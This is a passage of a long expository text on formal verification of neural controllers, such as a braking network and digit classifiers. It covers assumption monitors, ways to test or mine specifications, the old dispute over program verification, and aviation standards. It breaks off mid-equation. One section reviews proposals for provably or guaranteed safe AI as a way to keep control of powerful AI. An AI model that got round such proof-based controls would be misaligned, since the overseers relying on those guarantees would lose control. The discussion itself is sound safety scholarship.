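For a controller that uses a camera, someone has to specify which images it could receive in each state. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) explains that a verifier has to work out the images for a whole set of states at once, whereas a real camera produces only one at a time. Researchers therefore train a network to imitate the camera, as in the taxiing benchmark. The paper adds that the imitation doesn't have to match every pixel, provided that the controller responds to its images as it would to real ones. Tests can check this condition only on samples, as with the wildfire detector's imitation of blur.

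*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) applies the idea to automatic emergency braking. One network estimates the distance to a stationary obstacle from a 32-by-32-pixel image, and another uses this estimate and the true speed to set the brakes 20 times a second. The starting states cover distances from 0 to 60 metres and speeds from 0 to 30 metres per second, divided into 10,000 cells.

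Lighting and weather can change a picture even when distance and speed stay the same. Earlier imitations represented this variation with latent variables that had no units, but Akinwande and colleagues use physical quantities, each with a stated range. Their imitation also looks more like the original images, as measured by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures.

| Imitation of the camera | Structural similarity | Cells proved safe | Cells with a collision | Unresolved |
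|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier network, greyscale | 0.449 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| New network, colour | 0.823 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The complete result in the top row is an impressive computation, since the previous best method had left 38% of the cells unresolved. But it applies to the cruder imitation, which reproduces a scene's average brightness but not its structure. Nearly all the unresolved cells in the bottom row are ones the program hadn't reached yet. To make the colour version manageable, Akinwande and colleagues also replaced the network that estimates distance with a simpler type. The simpler type had an average error of 0.38 metres in a related comparison, against 0.17 for the original.

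Roughly 35% of cells have a collision, but most of these aren't the controller's fault. According to the equations for the car, full braking slows it by about 7.9 metres per second every second. In a little under a third of the combinations of distance and speed, the car is already too close to stop, whatever the controller does. The share of cells proved safe is therefore a poor measure of the controller's quality. Leaving out the starting states where a collision is unavoidable could give a much higher figure for the same car.

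Akinwande and colleagues state that they have no formal guarantee that their imitation matches the camera it replaces. The training and test images both came from a driving simulator, so the similarity scores only compare the imitation with simulated images. They plan to train on real camera data, which would provide much better evidence.

### Monitoring assumptions in operation

If nobody can prove in advance that the assumptions will hold, the vehicle can at least check them during operation. It can compare each action with the envelope, using the same formula that Teuber and colleagues give the verifier. This catches a forbidden action by the network, but it relies on the measured state being correct and on the vehicle obeying the model's equations.

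Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, monitor the assumptions that a proof depends on. These are of three kinds: that the system started in a state the proof covers, that it moves roughly as the equations predict, and that the sensor's errors stay within known limits. A monitor for each assumption uses the observations so far to estimate the probability that the assumption holds. If the proof needs two assumptions and their monitors report confidences M₁ and M₂, the simplest estimate of the probability that the proof applies is the product, M₁M₂.

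They tested this on a car climbing a hill and an underwater vehicle following a pipeline. One measure of how well a monitor predicts safety is how often it gives a safe run higher confidence than an unsafe one, which guessing would do 50% of the time. The product did so 78% of the time for the car and 82% for the underwater vehicle, better than either monitor alone. These monitors would be useful as warnings, but they are far less reliable than one would expect from the word "verified". In the confidence range where it was most overconfident, the product overstated the chance of safety by about 18 percentage points in both systems. Squaring the product removed the overconfidence for the underwater vehicle but hardly changed it for the car.

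A monitor often can't check directly whether an assumption holds. It has to use a sensor's own readings to judge whether the sensor is working, and a LiDAR beam lost to reflection looks just like a beam sent down an open corridor. A second sensor or a map of the building could expose the error, but the designers have to think of that failure in advance. A monitor also can't confirm that an intruder will fly straight for the next ten seconds, only that it has done so for the past minute.

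Multiplying the confidences also relies on the assumptions failing more or less independently. Ruchkin and colleagues found this roughly true in their experiments, but warn that multiplying can give an overconfident result when failures share a cause. Heavy rain, for example, can both blur a camera and lengthen the braking distance. Ruchkin and colleagues calibrate the monitors on recorded data, so someone has to judge whether the recordings resemble the conditions in which the vehicle will operate.

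An alarm helps only if there is still something safe to do. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest switching to a backup controller, performing a recovery manoeuvre or asking a person for help. If a car is travelling at 20 metres per second and is 15 metres from an obstacle, all three come too late. The monitor has to raise the alarm while the car still has room to stop, and calculating how much room it needs requires a model of the brakes.

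## How specifications are tested, and whether they can be learned

Engineers need to test a specification before anyone relies on it, because a verifier's UNSAT result looks the same whether the requirement is good or useless. A specification can be too weak, so that bad networks pass, or too strict, so that good ones fail. Weak specifications are more dangerous because people rarely investigate a successful proof. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), which tests how well language models write formal specifications for programming problems, contains examples of both mistakes. One model had to require that two numbers share no factor greater than 1, but required only that they not both be even, which lets through 3 and 6. Another wrote a condition so complicated that it excluded correct solutions.

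### Checks already in use on networks

The most direct check is to show each counterexample to someone who knows the application. The ACAS Xu researchers decided this way that property 2 was a bad requirement and that property 8 had exposed a bad network. A reviewer can also see when a property covers too broad a region of inputs. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, checked a property of digit classifiers over all possible images and found that the counterexamples were often random noise and that none looked close to a real digit.

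Reviewers have reason to re-examine a specification only when it produces a counterexample. The first braking specification produced none, so nobody would have looked at it again, even though a network that brakes too late also satisfies it.

Simulation can reveal that kind of weakness if engineers simulate the worst network that satisfies the specification. At 20 metres per second, that network starts braking 20 metres from the obstacle, and the vehicle hits it at about 9 metres per second. Simulating the braking network itself wouldn't reveal the weakness, because it stops the vehicle in time if it decides once a second. Simulation can still miss rare failures, as it did for fast aircraft in the ACAS Xu study, and it can't reveal the effects of anything the simulator leaves out, such as reflective walls.

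Engineers can measure how much real-world data a region covers by counting the held-out examples inside it. The balls around MNIST training images, for example, contained none of the test images. For software, *Spec-Harness* (2026) scores a program's precondition by both the share of valid inputs it accepts and the share of invalid inputs it rejects. Both scores are necessary, because a precondition that accepts everything scores perfectly on the first and close to zero on the second.

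For the braking car, the inputs that matter most are those where the obstacle is already within the stopping distance. If every combination of distance and speed were equally common, the original region would contain 30% of these inputs. The four speed bands from the section on solver queries would contain 87.5%, and the rest involve speeds below 20 metres per second. Figures from real recordings would be different and could be misleading, because ordinary driving includes very few near-collisions. A region could contain 99% of the recorded moments and none of the dangerous ones. Coverage also doesn't depend on the output condition, so a specification that forbade braking in the same region would get the same score.

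The last check in regular use is to move a bound until the verdict changes. For local robustness, this is the usual binary search for the largest ε for which the property can still be verified. In the braking example, an engineer who keeps the speed range fixed and raises the distance limit finds that the proof succeeds at every limit below 75 metres.

The engineer can compare this turning point with the stopping distance. It can also expose a suspicious bound. If a specification stops just short of where the proof fails, someone may have chosen the bound because the proof worked there. But the turning point shows only how the network behaves, not whether that behaviour is safe on the road. A network that braked only within 22 metres would have an equally sharp turning point at 22 metres, even if the car needed more distance to stop.

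The turning point may not describe the network correctly, because a verifier can return "unknown" before the property becomes false. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) describes test cases in which the region stops a small distance δ short of a decision boundary. The property is true by design, but it becomes harder for α,β-CROWN to prove as δ shrinks. An engineer should therefore treat a change from "proved" to "unknown" differently from a change to a confirmed counterexample.

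(The phrase "verdict boundary" has another meaning, which could cause confusion. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, use it for the depth in a branch-and-bound tree at which subproblems become provable. The region and the property stay fixed. Finding this depth quickly cut average verification time by 17% to 30%, but it doesn't test the specification.)

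### Checks borrowed from hardware and software

If a specification mistakenly requires its inputs to satisfy both d ≤ 0.2 and d ≥ 0.3, no input qualifies, so no counterexample exists and every network passes. Hardware engineers call such a result vacuous. *Bounded Loops* (2026) traces the idea to Beer and co-authors, who in 2001 showed how to detect formulas that hold only because their condition never arises. Kupferman and Vardi extended the method in 2003 to formulas with any part that doesn't affect the outcome. Commercial model checkers, which verify hardware designs and similar systems, now routinely include a vacuity check.

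An engineer can easily apply the check to a network by deleting the output condition from the query and running it again. The verifier should return SAT with some input in the region. If it returns UNSAT, the region is empty. To test the output condition, the engineer can instead delete the network from the original query and let y take any value. If the query is still UNSAT, the requirement holds for every possible network, so the result gives no information about this one.

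Kupferman and Vardi's broader test needs more interpretation. If the engineer removes the upper speed limit v ≤ 1 from the braking specification, the proof still succeeds, because a faster car only makes 2v − d larger. That is a strength here, because the proof also covers speeds above the limit. None of these tests would detect a region that is unreasonably small but not empty. For example, ACAS Xu property 4 applies only when two headings are exactly equal, but it would pass the emptiness test.

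Mutation testing is better at finding weak requirements. Engineers plant a fault and check whether the verdict changes. If the faulty version still passes, the specification doesn't rule out that fault. *Containment Verification* (2026) adapts this method from IronSpec, a 2024 tool for testing software specifications. The paper's procedure rejects a specification if the proof still succeeds after a language model inserts a plausible modelling error. SoundnessBench also used planted faults, but it tested verifiers and took the specification as given.

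The braking network has so few numbers that this is easy to try by hand. The table compares the original specification with the one with four speed bands.

| Fault planted in the network | Effect on the car | Original specification | Four speed bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2v becomes 0.5v | At 40 metres per second, brakes only within 50 metres and needs 100 to stop | passes | fails |
| d − 0.5 becomes d − 0.4 | At 20 metres per second, brakes within 70 metres instead of 75 | passes | passes |
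| The minus sign between the ReLUs becomes a plus | Brakes for every obstacle more than 50 metres away, even at low speed | passes | passes |

The first fault is a good reason to throw out the original specification. The second is harmless, but only someone who knows about stopping distances can tell. The third exposes a gap in both specifications, since neither ever requires the car to leave its brakes off, and so a network that always brakes would satisfy both.

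Engineers can also plant a fault in the property by replacing y > 0 with y ≤ 0. If both versions pass, the region must be empty. Like any testing, this method reveals only weaknesses that the planted faults expose.

### Mining a specification from the network

All these checks need a written specification, which is usually missing for tasks such as recognising a handwritten 1. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) conclude that the specification should be learned too.

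Their method builds on the earlier paper by Geng and colleagues about balls around training images. It relies on the observation that pictures of the same digit tend to activate the same neurons, even when their pixels differ a lot. A neural activation pattern lists neurons that must be active (with a positive output) and neurons that must be inactive. To mine the pattern for the digit 1, a program runs the network on every training image of a 1 and counts how often each neuron is active. For a threshold δ of 99%, it puts a neuron on the active list if at least 99% of the images activate it, puts it on the inactive list if at most 1% do, and otherwise leaves it out of the pattern.

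The input region is every possible image on which the network's neurons match the lists. It can have an irregular shape and contain images far apart in pixel distance. The verifier tries to prove that the network labels all of these images as 1. Fixing a neuron's state means the solver no longer has to try both the active and inactive cases of its ReLU. Marabou proved the property for the digit 1 at δ = 99% over the entire input space, which is far larger than any ball around an image.

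The choice of δ matters a great deal because lowering it puts more neurons on the lists, which shrinks the region. The following figures are totals for all ten digits on the 10,000 test images.

| Threshold δ | Images that match their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9,749 | 208 |
| 99% | 7,815 | 24 |
| 95% | 2,924 | 1 |
| 90% | 778 | 0 |

Geng and colleagues emphasise coverage of 84%, which is for the digit 1, the best of the ten. The average is 78%, still a large improvement on zero. At δ = 100%, the patterns overlap so much that the researchers could construct an input matching both patterns in any pair, whereas at 99% they proved that no input matches two. Someone therefore has to pick a threshold by balancing coverage against errors, and the errors are visible only because people had already labelled the test images.

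Geng and colleagues also combine patterns with ordinary balls. They took seven digit images around which the network was known to have counterexamples within the competition's permitted distance, at most 0.05. When they considered only the images in the ball that matched the pattern, they could prove robustness for six of the seven at a distance of 0.3. The network itself is no more robust than before, because the pattern only excludes the counterexamples from the region being checked, and someone could still give those images to the network.

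### Inherited mistakes

The 24 mismatches at δ = 99% show a difficulty with defining a region by the network's own behaviour. Three of them match the pattern for the digit 4 but have a different label in the dataset. A proof that the network classifies everything in that region as a 4 therefore also proves that its output differs from the dataset's label for those three.

Geng and colleagues reply that the dataset contains noisy and ambiguous images, which resemble the other digit to people as well as to the network. They say that the patterns behave as they should if one leaves those images out. That is plausible for many of them, since some MNIST digits really are illegible. But a person has to look at each image and decide, preferably without knowing what the network said. (The paper is also inconsistent here. It counts no mismatches for the digit 1 at 99%, but shows an image labelled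 7 that matches the verified pattern for 1.)

A mistake that is missing from the data is much harder to find. Suppose a team mines a pattern for the faulty braking network, which has 0.5v in place of 2v, from recordings of town driving, all below 20 metres per second. The examples are moments when the obstacle was within the stopping distance. In every one, the first ReLU is active and the second is inactive, so the pattern requires d < 0.5v and d ≤ 0.5. Inside that region, y equals 0.5v − d, which is always positive, so the verifier proves that the car brakes. The pattern covers 100% of any held-out recordings from the same town.

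A car approaching an obstacle on a motorway at 40 metres per second should have been braking for some time when it is 60 metres away. But d is 0.6 and 0.5v is only 0.5, so the network doesn't brake, and the input is outside the pattern. The proof is correct, but it covers only the situations where this network already brakes. Mining offers some protection, provided the dangerous cases were recorded. If the faulty network had been late in more than 1% of the examples, the first ReLU would have dropped off the list and the proof would have failed.

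### Shrinking the pattern

Mined patterns usually include more neurons than the proof needs. In their 2024 paper, Geng and colleagues remove the extra ones by dropping one neuron from the list, running the verifier and restoring the neuron if the proof fails or takes longer than five minutes. When they have tried every neuron, they have what they call a minimal pattern. Fewer requirements mean a larger region. For three digits they obtained these results:

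| Digit | Neurons in mined pattern | Neurons in minimal pattern | Test images covered before | Test images covered after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 751 | 480 | 71.5% | 98.8% |
| 1 | 745 | 491 | 70.1% | 98.6% |
| 4 | 712 | 506 | 75.2% | 97.5% |

(For the digit 1, the mined pattern's coverage is lower than the 84% in the earlier paper, although the network and threshold appear to be the same.)

Finding each minimal pattern took more than 700 calls to the verifier. A faster version, which drops random groups of neurons, needed 25 to 33 calls and covered about 93% to 94% of the test images. The method also worked on a small network for diagnosing breast cancer, where coverage rose from about 80% to 95%. Verification was not feasible on VGG-19, a large photograph classifier, so the researchers generated 100 adversarial examples for each selected image and found that the patterns rejected all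 of them. They present this as empirical evidence that patterns could help defend a network even without a proof.

The main result is the coverage, which is impressive. The algorithm keeps only patterns that verify, so we learn nothing new about the network from the fact that the final patterns all do. If a new image matches the pattern for 1, the proof guarantees that the network will label it 1, but running the network would show that too. The proof adds a guarantee that every other image with the same pattern gets the same label. Whether the image shows a 1 is a separate question, and the evidence for that is still the labels on other images.

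### AutoSpec and the human rules

A specification mined from labelled data instead of from a network can't inherit that network's mistakes. *AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) mines specifications from labelled data with a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the examples according to whether one input is above or below some value. The splits divide the input space into boxes, chosen so that the examples in each box have similar outputs. Each box becomes the input region of a specification, and the output condition is the most common label in the box or, for a numerical output, the range within one standard deviation of the box's average.

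To score a set of specifications, they use examples kept back from the tree. An example is a true positive if it is in a box and its recorded output is allowed, a false positive if it is in a box and its output isn't allowed, and a false negative if it is in no box. Then

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives),

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives),

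and the F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two. Precision measures how often the specifications agree with what happened, while recall measures coverage.

AutoSpec was compared with human specifications on one task, predicting the next data rate of a mobile network from the previous four. Under the human rules, a steady rise or fall should continue and a stable rate should stay stable.

| Source of the specifications | Precision | Recall | F1 |
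|---|---|---|---|
| Human rules | 89.6% | 38.9% | 54.2% |
| Decision tree (AutoSpec) | 71.9% | 99.97% | 83.6% |
| Equal-sized grid of boxes | 77.6% | 99.5% | 87.2% |

Jin and colleagues emphasise AutoSpec's higher F1 score. This is a fair measure if coverage and accuracy matter equally, although a plain grid scores even higher on this task. But precision should probably matter more to someone who wants to prove a safety property. About 28% of the real measurements that AutoSpec's boxes cover violate its specifications, so a network that predicted the future perfectly would fail verification. The figure for the human rules is about 10%. Those rules leave most situations unspecified, which is a serious gap, but it is easy to see.

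The tree is much more useful on other data. It reached 99.96% precision with complete coverage on detecting network intrusions from 78 measurements, a task for which the human experts couldn't write any rules. But its precision was only 43% on a radio task with 4,096 inputs, and Jin and colleagues list inputs of that size as an open problem.

They also give each specification a statistical guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, its true accuracy is no lower than its measured accuracy minus

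√(ln(1/δ) / 2N),

where N is the number of examples. For 50,000 examples and δ = 5%, the deduction is about half a percentage point. However, this accuracy counts every example outside the box as correct. A box that contained 50 of the 50,000 examples and was wrong about all of them would have an accuracy of 99.9%. This helps to explain how more than 97% of specifications can meet their guarantees in every experiment, even for a method with a precision of 38%. The formula also assumes that someone fixed the specification before seeing the examples, whereas the tree was built from them.

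Jin and colleagues then trained a small network on the data-rate task and verified it against the learned specifications. In one counterexample, the network predicted a sharp fall after a steadily rising history. They reasonably call this an anomaly, but they recognised it as one because they expected a rising trend to continue, which is one of the human rules AutoSpec was meant to improve on.

They respond to the worry about wrong specifications by saying that experts are fallible too and also learn from observing a system. They suggest keeping only the specifications that score well, and acknowledge that the guarantees may fail if conditions differ from the training data. I think they are right that experts are fallible, but an engineer who understands braking can state a requirement for a speed that nobody has recorded, whereas a tree built from recordings has no basis for one. Somebody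 also has to decide what counts as scoring well, how deep the tree may grow and how wide an output range is still useful.

### Using a second network as the specification

Xie and colleagues take a different approach to requirements that nobody can write in pixels. They want to verify that a car slows down when it sees a stop sign. They train a second network g to recognise stop signs and call it a specification network. If f controls the car, the property is

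for every image x, if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate".

The solver receives the constraints for both networks with the same image as input. This took only modest changes to Marabou. (Even specialists can slip on the negation. The paper's main theorem says that the property holds if its negation is satisfiable, when it should say unsatisfiable.)

When g detects a sign that isn't there, the mistake is easier to find than when it misses a real one. If g detects a stop sign in a picture of a tree, the specification requires the car to brake for the tree. A good controller then fails verification, and a reviewer who looks at the counterexample will see why. But if g misses a snow-covered sign, the specification requires nothing, so f can miss the sign too and still pass, with no counterexample to reveal the mistake.

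Xie and colleagues tested a simpler version on digits and German traffic signs: if g recognises a particular class, f must output that class. Every digit classifier failed, apart from one query that timed out. Every traffic-sign classifier passed, which the researchers believe was due to the low resolution of the images. The traffic-sign result is surprising because the outputs of two separately trained networks had to be consistent on every possible image, including static. Another possible explanation is that some specification networks never output "yes", which would make the property vacuous. Xie and colleagues report neither a check for this nor the accuracy of the specification networks. Using the solver to find one image for which g outputs "yes" would rule out vacuity, and running g on the labelled test signs would show how many it recognises.

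They also use a specification network to restrict a property to realistic images. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input, and it usually does this badly on unfamiliar images, so the property applies only if the autoencoder's error is at most ε. The two counterexamples they show from this method look much more like digits than the noise they got without it. But somebody again has to choose ε, and the researchers tried ten values. Their formula is also weaker than their description of it. They write that the classifier should label realistic images correctly and with high confidence, but the formula requires only confidence, so a classifier that is confidently wrong would satisfy it.

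To guard against mistakes in g, Xie and colleagues recommend training it on different data from f, preferably with a different architecture. They also suggest that regulators or inspection bodies could supply reference networks. This could work well because, if the stop-sign property holds for every image, g also misses every sign that f misses, so f can't have a higher miss rate than g. A regulator could test one network thoroughly, and every manufacturer that proved the property would benefit from those tests. The regulator would still have to collect enough pictures of stop signs at dusk, in snow and behind branches, and decide how many g may miss.

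## What the claim "verified safe" can mean

Every method in the previous section for testing or learning a specification left a person something to decide, such as how many stop signs a regulator's network is allowed to miss. Better tools may leave people fewer decisions, but according to an old argument about ordinary software, tools can never eliminate them all.

### Why some judgement remains

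A proof connects formal objects, such as formulas, programs and mathematical functions. It cannot establish that "y > 0" means that a car brakes, because a car is not a formal object. An engineer can try to make the question formal by writing equations for the car and proving that the network and the equations together rule out a collision, but this proof assumes that the equations describe the car. The engineer may derive the equations from a model of the tyres, but then the proof assumes that the model describes rubber on wet asphalt. Each step replaces an assumption with a theorem that rests on a new assumption. The series stops only when somebody measures something and judges the measurement good enough.

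Because of this regress, some judgement will always remain, but the amount can shrink and the judgements can get better. For example, nobody can check whether 20 metres is "near", but a test driver can check in an afternoon whether a car slows by 8 metres per second every second.

### The dispute over program verification

Computer scientists argued about this long before anyone verified a neural network. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, writes that Alan Turing (in 1948) and John von Neumann each showed how to prove a small program correct. By the 1970s researchers hoped to do the same for large programs, and De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, predicted that they would fail.

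They argued mainly that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process, in which colleagues read the proof, retell it, generalise it and use it. Nobody will read a 20,000-line proof about a 300-line program, so it can't earn trust that way. They also predicted that a verifier's message about any real program "will never read 'VERIFIED'". Later work contradicts this prediction. Researchers have verified an operating-system kernel and a compiler, and a small checker can now go through a proof that no person would read.

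Two shorter objections in the same article have held up much better. One is that people's requirements are informal and programs are formal, so "the transition itself must necessarily be informal". The other is that a proof that a program meets its specification is worth something only if people derived the two independently. In practice, people change the program when it fails the specification, or change the specification after seeing what the program does. Neural network verification has plenty of examples. Researchers tune epsilons to what a solver can prove, and the wildfire team took its lowest fire intensity from tests of the detector itself.

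De Millo and colleagues also warned that people who believe a system can't fail tend to remove its safeguards. The designers of Euclid, a language meant for verified programs, had left out special handling for run-time errors because verified programs shouldn't have any. A team that removes a car's backup controller because its network is "verified" would make the same mistake.

*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) begins with a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. The station's radar signals were reflecting off the rising Moon. People worked out that an attack was unlikely, partly because Khrushchev was in New York. A proof that the software met its specification would probably not have helped, because the designers hadn't thought of the Moon and so wouldn't have put it in the specification.

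Smith distinguished a program's relationship to a model of the world from the model's relationship to the world. Program verification deals with the first, and he held that nobody had a theory of the second. He therefore wanted computer scientists to say "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". One of his examples is a program that takes a number C and must find A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14, which satisfies the specification. The programmer adds that neither answer may be 1, but a program that returns −1 and −14 satisfies that too.

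His point about simulation applies to neural networks. A simulator is built from a model, so running a program in it tests the program against the model but does not test whether the model matches the world. Networks that researchers train to imitate a camera, using pictures from a driving simulator, have this limitation.

Fetzer (1988), in *Program verification*, made the strongest claim of the three, that a complete guarantee of how a program will perform on a machine is impossible even in theory. He argued that people can prove things about algorithms because algorithms are logical structures, but can know what a running program will do only from experience, because running it is a physical process. The article drew angry letters. One, *Editorial Process Verification*, objected that verification had never aimed at an absolute guarantee.

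The best reply came from the logician Jon Barwise, who pointed out in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989) that Fetzer's argument applies to all applied mathematics. Nobody can prove that a bridge obeys the equations for stress, but engineers have good reasons to believe that it nearly does. A theorem about a model carries over to the world if the model fits well enough. That fit usually can't be proved, though it can be well supported. Barwise called the mistake of forgetting this condition the Fallacy of Identification.

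He also observed that some models fit much better than others. People build computers to behave like their mathematical descriptions, so those descriptions are unusually reliable. A computer's surroundings and users are far harder to model, and he thought that many so-called bugs come from situations the designers didn't anticipate. This suggests that a verifier's model of a network, even with its rounding problems, deserves more trust than a model of a road.

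Several people on the other side also made concessions. Smith accepted that attempting a proof forces people to state their model explicitly and often uncovers mistakes. John Dobson and Brian Randell, whom Barwise quotes, said that a proof shows that certain kinds of error are impossible. Leslie Lamport answered De Millo and colleagues in a 1979 *Letter to the Editor*. In his note on the letter, he wrote that they had made some excellent observations but offered a false choice between ignoring verification and believing its most naive supporters.

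### Where the errors were in verified software

If proof removes some kinds of error and leaves others, people should be able to look for the rest. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) did this for IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems with machine-checked proofs. Each system keeps copies of the same data on several servers, which requires a notoriously intricate protocol. The team read the code, tested it with lost and duplicated messages, and spent more than eight months looking specifically for protocol errors.

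| Where the bug was | Number | An example |
|---|---|---|
| The protocol, which the proofs covered | 0 | none |
| The layer connecting verified code to the network and disk | 11 | Chapar assumed a reliable network but used one that can duplicate messages, so an old value could overwrite a newer one |
| The verification tools | 3 | an unexpected signal could make the framework accept an incorrect program |
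| The specification | 2 | a test of a client program checked a condition that was always true |

The absence of protocol bugs is impressive, because the same team found many in mature, unverified systems. But the 16 bugs found elsewhere weren't minor. Nine of the 11 in the connecting layer could crash or hang a server. They came from assumptions the proofs relied on that didn't hold on the real machine, such as "the disk writes each entry completely or not at all". IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified parts, had no bugs in that layer. Extending the proof therefore seems to help, as the replies to Fetzer would suggest.

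The other specification bug was in IronFleet. Its servers ignored repeated requests so that a request sent twice would be carried out only once. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the gap and had never understood the property to cover repeated requests, so two groups of experts had expected different things from the same formal specification.

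Three prototypes are a small sample, and the team concentrated on source code and specifications, so it may have missed bugs elsewhere. Specifications accounted for two of the 16 bugs, but their share is probably larger for neural networks. A protocol for copying data already has an accepted definition of correct behaviour, whereas people have to invent one for an image classifier.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer whom egdaylight quotes, writes that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements".

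### Proposals for guaranteed safe AI

Some AI researchers want to rely on proofs for much more than collision avoidance. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro (2023) argue that proof is the only way to keep control of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. They propose that powerful AI should write the proofs, since a simple program can check a proof no matter how clever its author is. If a network is too complicated to verify, AI would extract what the network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. Hardware would run only code that came with a valid proof.

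This answers the old objection that proofs are too long for people to write or read. It helps much less with the informal step, because people still supply the requirements. AI could draft these too, but the mistakes in *Verus-SpecGym* suggest that people would have to check its drafts.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, David Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) include the informal step in their framework, which has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification says which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm. They rank world models by how much trust people can place in them, from no model, through models audited by human experts, to models proved to be sound simplifications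 of the laws of physics. They rank specifications in a similar way.

The regress argument still applies to this framework, because its guarantee holds only "according to the world model". Even a model derived from physics depends on measurements of where things are and what they are made of. The framework is useful mainly because it makes the world model a separate object that people can inspect and criticise. In most neural network verification, the world model is spread across an epsilon, a dataset and conversion code.

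In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) doubts that such guarantees will cover the threats people worry about most. He argues that proofs apply to symbols, and that the available models of things like human biology are rough approximations that need more data than anyone can collect. He also argues that someone who receives a machine with a proof of safety has to inspect it physically to confirm that it matches its description, and has to do so again as the machine changes. In the case of the braking car, a program can quickly confirm that the network file is the one that was verified, but somebody has to check the brake pads periodically.

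Dickson's argument is persuasive about open-ended harms such as a new disease, but weaker against narrow guarantees. An engineer needs only limits that are certain to be wide enough, not an accurate model of everything a car might meet, and can often design the system to make such limits easy to find. The proof that a car stays on a six-metre road in a crosswind doesn't depend on predicting the wind, because it covers every change in the wind up to a stated size.

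Later work has mostly tried to represent doubt about the world model instead of removing it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that has no goals of its own. It would generate many theories that fit the data, weigh them by probability, and estimate the chance that another system's proposed action causes harm. Because it considers many theories, one wrong theory matters less. People still have to judge whether any of the theories is true or close to it, and what chance of harm is acceptable. On a much smaller scale, Akinwande and colleagues' camera model similarly allows for uncertainty about lighting and weather.

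### Separating two kinds of doubt

Safety engineers can organise such judgements in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. Smaller claims support the main claim, and evidence supports the smaller claims. John Rushby's *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases* (2013) distinguishes doubt about whether the premises are true from doubt about whether the conclusion follows from them. A computer can settle the second kind if people write the argument as a formal proof. Reviewers can then spend all their time on the premises.

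This also makes it possible to add up the doubt. If premises A₁ to Aₙ together imply the conclusion C, then

P(C is false) ≤ P(A₁ is false) + … + P(Aₙ is false).

If a conclusion follows from six premises, each with a 1% chance of being false, it has at most a 6% chance of being false. This bound holds even if a common cause such as heavy rain makes several premises fail together, whereas multiplying the confidence in each premise assumes they fail independently. The six probabilities are usually expert opinions, so the bound is only as reliable as those opinions.

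Rushby's approach would have changed the discussion at Thule. To argue deductively from radar echoes to missiles, someone has to write down a premise such as "only missiles produce echoes like these". A reviewer can then challenge that premise, though might still not think of the Moon. In Assurance 2.0, his later work with Robin Bloomfield, Rushby asks reviewers to search for such objections and record the answer to each.

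### What standards ask for

Aviation has accepted formal proof as evidence since 2011, when the standards body RTCA published DO-333, a supplement to its main standard for aircraft software. Under DO-333, an applicant may use proofs in place of some reviews and tests. The notation must have a precise mathematical meaning. The applicant must justify the soundness of the method, and must describe and justify every assumption behind the analysis. The applicant must also still run some tests on the real hardware.

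The first of these conditions would be hard for a neural network to meet, because ONNX has no formal semantics. The main standard also calls for engineers to trace code back to requirements, and nobody can say which requirement a particular weight serves.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been writing guidance for that gap. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA asks applicants to define an operational design domain (the conditions in which the system is supposed to work) and to show that their data represents those conditions. It treats formal methods as one possible source of evidence. EASA had already examined these methods with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace in a 2023 report, using a network that predicts the remaining life of aircraft parts. In November 2025 the agency moved from guidance towards rules by opening a consultation on detailed specifications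 for trustworthy AI in aviation.

The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, from 2023, describes how to choose and apply formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. It also describes which kinds of property they can establish, including stability (whether the output stays the same across a region of inputs) and reachability (which outputs are possible). It doesn't specify how large the region (epsilon) should be for a particular application, such as detecting pedestrians. A team can therefore follow the standard and still prove something of little use, unless someone who knows the application chose the region.

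DO-333's requirement that assumptions be justified is the most valuable of these to a reader of a safety document, because it rules out saying only that a network is verified.

### Rewriting the claim

For the braking network, "this network is verified safe" could be replaced with the following:

*A car using this network never hits a stationary obstacle at 1 metre per second or more, provided that it travels at no more than 40 metres per second and that the assumptions listed below hold.*

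The original specification, with its 20 metres and 20 metres per second, is too weak to support this. A better requirement is to brake whenever the obstacle is at most three seconds away at the current speed. In metres and seconds this is D ≤ 3V, and in the network's units it is d ≤ 1.2v.

The proof about the car assumes that the network decides ten times a second and that the distance sensor is off by at most 2 metres. Suppose that the car currently has more than its stopping distance, V²/16, ahead of it. If it brakes, the distance ahead and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount, so it can still stop. If it doesn't brake, the sensor must have reported more than 3V, so the true distance is more than 3V − 2. The car covers 0.1V before the next decision, and it can still stop then if

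3V − 2 ≥ 0.1V + V²/16.

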